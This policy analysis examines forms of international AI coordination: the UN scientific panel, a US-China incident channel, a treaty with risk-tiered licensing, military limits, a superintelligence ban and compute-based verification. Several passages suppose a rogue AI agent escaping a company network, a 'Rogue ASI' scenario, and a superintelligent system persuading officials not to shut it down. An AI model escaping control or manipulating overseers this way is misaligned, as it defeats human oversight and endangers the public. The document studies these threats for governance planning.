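The International AI Safety Report began when countries at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI, and an interim version appeared in May 2024 (Cass-Beggs, Clare et al., *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, 2024). The first full edition followed in January 2025. The 2026 edition drew on the OECD's four paths for AI progress, the lowest of which soon went out of date.

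The United Nations has a newer body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members come from 37 countries and include doctors, economists and a philosopher. The co-chairs are the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. The members took up their posts in February 2026 and wrote a preliminary report in about six weeks.

At a United Nations briefing on 1 July, Ressa said that AI progress was accelerating, power was concentrating, and no expert could promise that the most advanced systems would follow instructions. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts designed to be too hard for AI, had risen from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. The United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's largest AI clusters.

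Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people who all have to agree tend to settle near the middle. The finding on control seems to be an example. Bengio had said the panel would not describe loss of control as a plausible consequence, but its members could still agree on the weaker claim that nobody can guarantee control. Governments should treat the report as a minimum and look elsewhere for the less likely dangers.

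The panel makes no recommendations. When a reporter asked why it had not proposed an international body to test new models before release, Bengio replied that this was not the panel's role, and later added that recommendations would politicise its work. He is probably right, since the United States and China can both accept a finding about AI's abilities without accepting a treaty. But this leaves every decision to governments, and the UN's new forum for them, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, lasted only two days, 6 and 7 July. If all 193 member states spoke during two seven-hour days, each would have about four minutes to state its position, with no time left to negotiate.

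Joint assessment works best in slower scenarios, such as AI Stall and Precarious Precipice, where governments have time to act on a report. In a fast take-off, the evidence would arrive too late. A few companies also hold much of the most useful evidence, as METR found when Anthropic redacted parts of its assessment.

### The same facts, different worries

Governments that accept the same facts may still want different things. American officials worry about losing their lead in AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). British officials worry more about depending on American or Chinese companies, a concern reflected in their scenarios Transformation Economy and Open Frontier.

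China says that AI should remain under human control and that the UN should lead the work on a new international institution. A country that is somewhat behind in AI has good reasons to want rules that restrain the leader and a forum where every state has a voice, and the leader has good reasons to call such rules harmful. Both positions may be sincere. But a scientific panel can't resolve the disagreement, because it is about who should gain from AI rather than how fast AI is improving.

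### Warning one another in an emergency

A crisis channel is a line of communication that governments set up in advance, with known officials at each end. In every run of RAND's rogue AI game, the players wanted a crisis channel to Beijing. European officials found that negotiating during a crisis took too long.

The United States and China announced such a channel after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI as the seventh outcome. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints the White House's wording, which is almost the same but calls the technology "Super Intelligence". This is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so a reader who took it to mean AI far beyond human ability would misunderstand what the two sides had agreed.

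Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The table separates what the governments wrote down from what officials only said or the press reported.

| Subject | In writing | Only said or reported |
|---|---|---|
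| AI dialogue | Both governments: an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by or in November | Bessent: the two sides also expect to compare ways of testing models before release |
| Incident channel | Both governments: they will establish one | Bessent: it is for direct alerts about serious incidents |
| Military crisis communication | China: the armed forces will conclude a memorandum as soon as possible | – |
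| Human control of military AI | No joint text | Bessent: the leaders agreed that people must always be involved |
| General limits on AI | No joint text | Press report: the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" |

*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports Bessent's remarks about testing, which he made in a speech on 10 November. He made his claim about military AI in a television interview the day after the Shenzhen meeting, referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", a much smaller category. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. China's account, which Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) quotes in *The AI arms race has a new front*, has only the broader phrase "always under human control".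 The "minimum guardrails" come from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which also reports that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence without going into a definition.

A spoken understanding can give negotiators a basis for a written agreement, but until there is a text, generals in either country have no agreed rule to follow. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

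The incident channel is in writing, but as late as 17 November, public statements did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. The alert threshold matters because a government may prefer to keep quiet about an incident.

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a company's network and could cause a disaster in which two countries would each lose 100 points. If the first country's government warned the second, the chance of disaster would halve, but the first would lose 3 points in secrets and embarrassment. It gains from reporting only if it thinks the chance of disaster is above 6 per cent. Counting both countries' losses, reporting is worthwhile above 3 per cent. Between those figures, the government stays silent although the two countries together would be better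 off if it reported the escape.

Governments could narrow this gap by making reports less damaging to the states that send them. For example, they could promise not to publish reports, or exchange minor ones so often that sending one no longer looks like an admission of fault. Graded alerts, like those that participants in the 2021 pandemic exercise wanted, would also help.

The channel would be most useful in Precarious Precipice, where accidents with unreliable AI agents may spread across borders, and in Hypercompetition, where one side could mistake a malfunction for an attack. It would do little in Hyperpower, because whoever controls the only superintelligence has no need to answer. It could help only at the start of Rogue ASI. Cass-Beggs and da Mota want governments to have joint plans for isolating or destroying the data centre where a rogue system emerges and, if that fails, for shutting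 down the internet and much of the world's computing. The channel would therefore have to work without the internet. They regard such plans as a last resort, since such an intelligent system might persuade officials not to act.

### Common standards among allies

Allies can do more than rivals because they already share intelligence and trade heavily with one another. They could agree on a safety test, accredit bodies to run it and accept one another's results. A company would then test its model once and, if it passed, sell it throughout the alliance. If the model failed, the company would lose access to all those markets.

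Much of the existing international coordination on AI is voluntary or leaves large gaps. Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe a voluntary G7 code of conduct for companies and a network of national AI safety institutes that governments launched in Seoul in 2024. Any country may join the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, but each member can decide how it applies to the private sector. This is a large gap because private companies build most frontier AI. Stricter common standards would also need the United States to take part, and its president argued against regulation during the autumn of 2026.

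In the British scenario Augmented Growth, allies have common standards but struggle to confirm that everyone complies. Two countries' institutes could reduce this problem by testing the same model separately and comparing results. Models that never go on sale would be harder to deal with. A company that uses its best system only for its own research doesn't need access to a foreign market for that system, and in *AI 2027* the dangerous acceleration begins with this kind of internal use.

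Allied standards suit the AI Stall scenario, where most of the danger comes from criminals misusing widely available systems. They also suit the Precarious Precipice scenario, where Cass-Beggs and da Mota want common reliability rules for AI in critical sectors such as power supply. These standards do much less about a rival outside the alliance, or about open-weight models that anyone can download from abroad.

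### A convention with protocols

Cass-Beggs and colleagues at CIGI propose a binding treaty, the Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges. The convention would set out a shared objective and general principles, and establish a regular conference of its members. Firm obligations would go into protocols, which states would negotiate and sign separately. Possible subjects for protocols include access to AI, the sharing of its profits, the concentration of power and military use. The first protocol would deal with catastrophic risks to public safety, because the harm could be severe and come soon, and because every state has an interest in avoiding it.

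This design lets states agree on easy matters without waiting for the hard ones. It worked well for the ozone layer, where states adopted the Vienna Convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol, which restricted the damaging chemicals, two years later. But the United States joined the 1992 climate convention and never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emissions cuts. A leading AI power could likewise accept the principles without taking on the obligations.

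The safety protocol would sort AI systems by the risk they pose to the whole world.

| Assessed global risk | What the protocol would allow |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Development under whatever rules each country chooses |
| Manageable | Development with a licence, which national authorities could issue under common standards |
| Tolerable | Development only in a joint international laboratory |
| Unacceptable | No development until better safety methods reduce the risk |

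A council of governments would decide how much risk to accept, and a scientific commission would estimate how much risk each type of system poses. An agency would set standards and monitor compliance, and an adjudicator would settle disputes. A joint laboratory would be the only place allowed to train systems above the licensing limit, so companies could not gain by skipping precautions to build them first. The laboratory would also concentrate a great deal of power, which is the main danger in Hyperpower.

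For comparison, Cass-Beggs and colleagues cite nuclear power, where regulators typically require the chance of severe damage to a reactor core to be below 1 in 10,000 a year. If 20 AI systems each carried that much risk of a global catastrophe, the total would be about 0.2 per cent a year, or 2 per cent over a decade. A reactor accident mostly harms one region, so states would presumably want a much lower limit for AI. But nobody can yet measure such small risks for an AI system, and the proposal describes the methods as being in their infancy.

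When scientists disagree, the council would rely on the most cautious reasonable estimate of the risk. If estimates ranged from 0.001 to 5 per cent, it would use 5 per cent. This gives developers a reason to pay for better research into risk, but it also gives the most pessimistic expert great influence, so governments would fight over who counts as reasonable.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues test the protocol against two futures. If AI advances slowly and researchers learn to control it, most regulation stays national and the joint laboratory has little to do. If AI advances quickly and nobody can control it, licensing becomes strict and even the laboratory does not train the most powerful models it could. This flexibility is a strength, but the two futures differ only in technology. A harder test would be a future in which one of the leading powers refuses to join. In December 2026, when the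 convention was still a proposal, that looked like the most realistic future.

### Military limits and a ban on superintelligence

States could agree on some limits before a full convention. Cass-Beggs and da Mota want states to restrict AI in key military decisions, above all the launch of nuclear weapons, to prevent what they call hyperwar, in which AI systems escalate a conflict faster than people can follow. They also want rivals to agree beforehand on the steps of sabotage and retaliation, so that neither side mistakes a limited attack for the start of a larger conflict.

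The understanding that Bessent described would be an example of such coordination, but "involved" can mean many things. It could describe an officer who has ten minutes to study a target and can refuse it, or one who has two seconds to approve a list of 50. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work. A useful text would at least name the decisions it covers and require that the person have enough time and information to refuse.

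Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend the strictest form of coordination, a ban on AGI and superintelligence until the risk is tolerable. Scientists would define the abilities above which a system needs permission and estimate its risks and benefits. Political bodies, advised by citizens, would decide how much risk to accept.

A ban on superintelligence would have to take effect before anyone built it, because superintelligence would be hard to reverse in all three Ottawa scenarios that include it. The ban would be unnecessary in the AI Stall scenario, where nobody can build such a system. It is also hard to decide where the ban should begin, because AI research becomes automated gradually. A treaty would have to stop companies well short of the danger, and they would object that they were giving up safe and profitable products. A single country with enough chips could defeat the ban by refusing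 to join or by cheating.

### What verification would need

Inspectors can check a rule only if it concerns something they can observe. A ban on building superintelligence does not meet this condition, so a treaty would need a substitute, such as a limit on the computing used to train a model. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would keep about 8,000 chips busy for a year if each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 per cent of its capacity. A site of that size needs a large electricity supply, which would help inspectors find it.

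However, the limit would soon become ineffective. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a level of ability that required 8,000 chips would require about 1,300 after one year, 220 after two and fewer than 40 after three, which would fit in an ordinary office. In his December 2026 article on measuring capabilities, Kaplan wrote that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A treaty limit set at that level would not have covered those models.

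Verification would therefore need several kinds of evidence:

- **A register of chips.** Inspectors have to know who owns advanced chips and where they are, including chips that customers rent from abroad.
- **A record of use.** They need proof of how much computing went into each training run, preferably from devices that do not reveal the company's methods.
- **Tests of models.** Evaluators have to examine the finished system, because computing alone is a poor guide to ability.
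- **A way to find hidden projects.** This means protection for whistleblowers, national intelligence, and the right to visit a suspicious site at short notice.
- **A judge and a penalty.** Someone other than the accused state has to decide whether it cheated, and cheating has to cost more than it gains.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that many of the necessary technologies are not ready. Imperfect methods might still be enough when combined. In the hypothetical race with a large prize for the winner, inspectors needed about a 76 per cent chance of catching a cheat. Three methods that each have a 40 per cent chance would together reach 78 per cent if they failed independently. In practice they often would not; for example, a state that kept its chips off the register would also defeat the record of use, leaving only the search for hidden projects, with its 40 per cent chance of catching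 the cheat.

Inspectors would also make mistakes. If they checked 100 honest data centres and had a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm at each, the chance of at least one false accusation would be 87 per cent. The treaty would need a way to resolve false accusations quickly and privately, before a government used one as an excuse to leave.

Some rules are harder to check than others. Data centres are difficult to hide, but a requirement for human approval may depend on a software setting that an army can change in minutes. Inspectors could watch exercises and read procedures, but that wouldn't prove what the army would do in a war. Inspections also expose secrets to possible spies, and the countries with the most valuable AI would have the most to lose.

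### Countries without frontier companies

Canada and most other countries have no frontier AI company to restrain, which is why Cass-Beggs and da Mota want them to start building agreements that the AI powers can join later. One objection is that these agreements would not bind the countries that matter. A reporter at the UN briefing said the United States and China hold roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power. By that estimate, a treaty that every other country signed and obeyed would cover only the remaining tenth. Earlier treaties give this objection some support. No state with nuclear weapons has joined the 2017 treaty that bans them. Canada led the campaign for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left the mine ban after Russia invaded Ukraine, because they did not want to be bound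 by a rule that Russia ignored.

The objection is convincing against a coalition that wants to restrain superintelligence by itself, but weaker against one that prepares for the powers to change their minds. Coalition members could try out inspections on their own data centres, agree on a common form for incident reports, and train people to test models. This work costs little, and a crisis may leave no time for it. It has some value even if the powers never join, because members still need to know what foreign AI systems are doing in their hospitals and power grids.

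Such countries also have some bargaining power. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. American companies would hate to lose the European market. Threatening to withhold any of this would be risky for countries that depend on the United States for their defence, so the leverage is probably better for getting access and information than for forcing a ban.

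What such countries want in return also matters. Cass-Beggs and colleagues point out that only 37 per cent of people in Africa use the internet, against 91 per cent in Europe, so most of the gains from AI may go elsewhere. They discuss a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to give away profits above a very high level, such as 1 per cent of world output. Companies can make that promise more easily now, before any of them has made such profits. A coalition that asked for a share of the benefits as well as for safety would attract more members, though it would give the leading powers another reason to refuse.

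### Which forms suit which futures

The table shows which forms of coordination could help with each of the five Ottawa scenarios. "Prevent" means the form could help stop the scenario from arising, and "manage" means it could help states deal with the scenario's dangers. An asterisk marks a cell with some support from games or past practice.

| Form | AI Stall | Precarious Precipice | Hypercompetition | Hyperpower | Rogue ASI |
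|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared assessment | Manage* | Manage | Prevent | Prevent | Prevent |
| Crisis channel | Manage | Manage* | Manage | Little use | Manage, briefly* |
| Standards among allies | Manage | Manage | Little use | Little use | Little use |
| Limits on military use | Manage | Manage | Manage | Little use | Little use |
| Licensing with inspections | Manage | Manage | Prevent* | Prevent | Prevent |
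| Ban on superintelligence | Little use | Manage | Prevent | Prevent | Prevent |
| Coalition of other states | Manage | Manage | Little use alone | Little use alone | Little use alone |

None of these scenarios has happened, so even the four cells with asterisks rest on indirect evidence. The UN panel showed that scientists from 37 countries can agree on the state of present-day AI, but not that governments will act on what they agree. The European exercises support having a crisis channel in Precarious Precipice because their emergency involved AI below the level of AGI. RAND's rogue AI game supports having a crisis channel in Rogue ASI, but its AI agents were much weaker than a superintelligence. The broken agreements in Intelligence Rising are a reason to prefer licensing with inspections to licensing without them.

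The other 31 cells are judgements, some much more certain than others. For example, a ban is of little use in AI Stall by definition. The least certain are the "prevent" entries for licensing and the ban, which depend on every state with enough chips taking part and on inspectors discovering a secret project before it succeeds.
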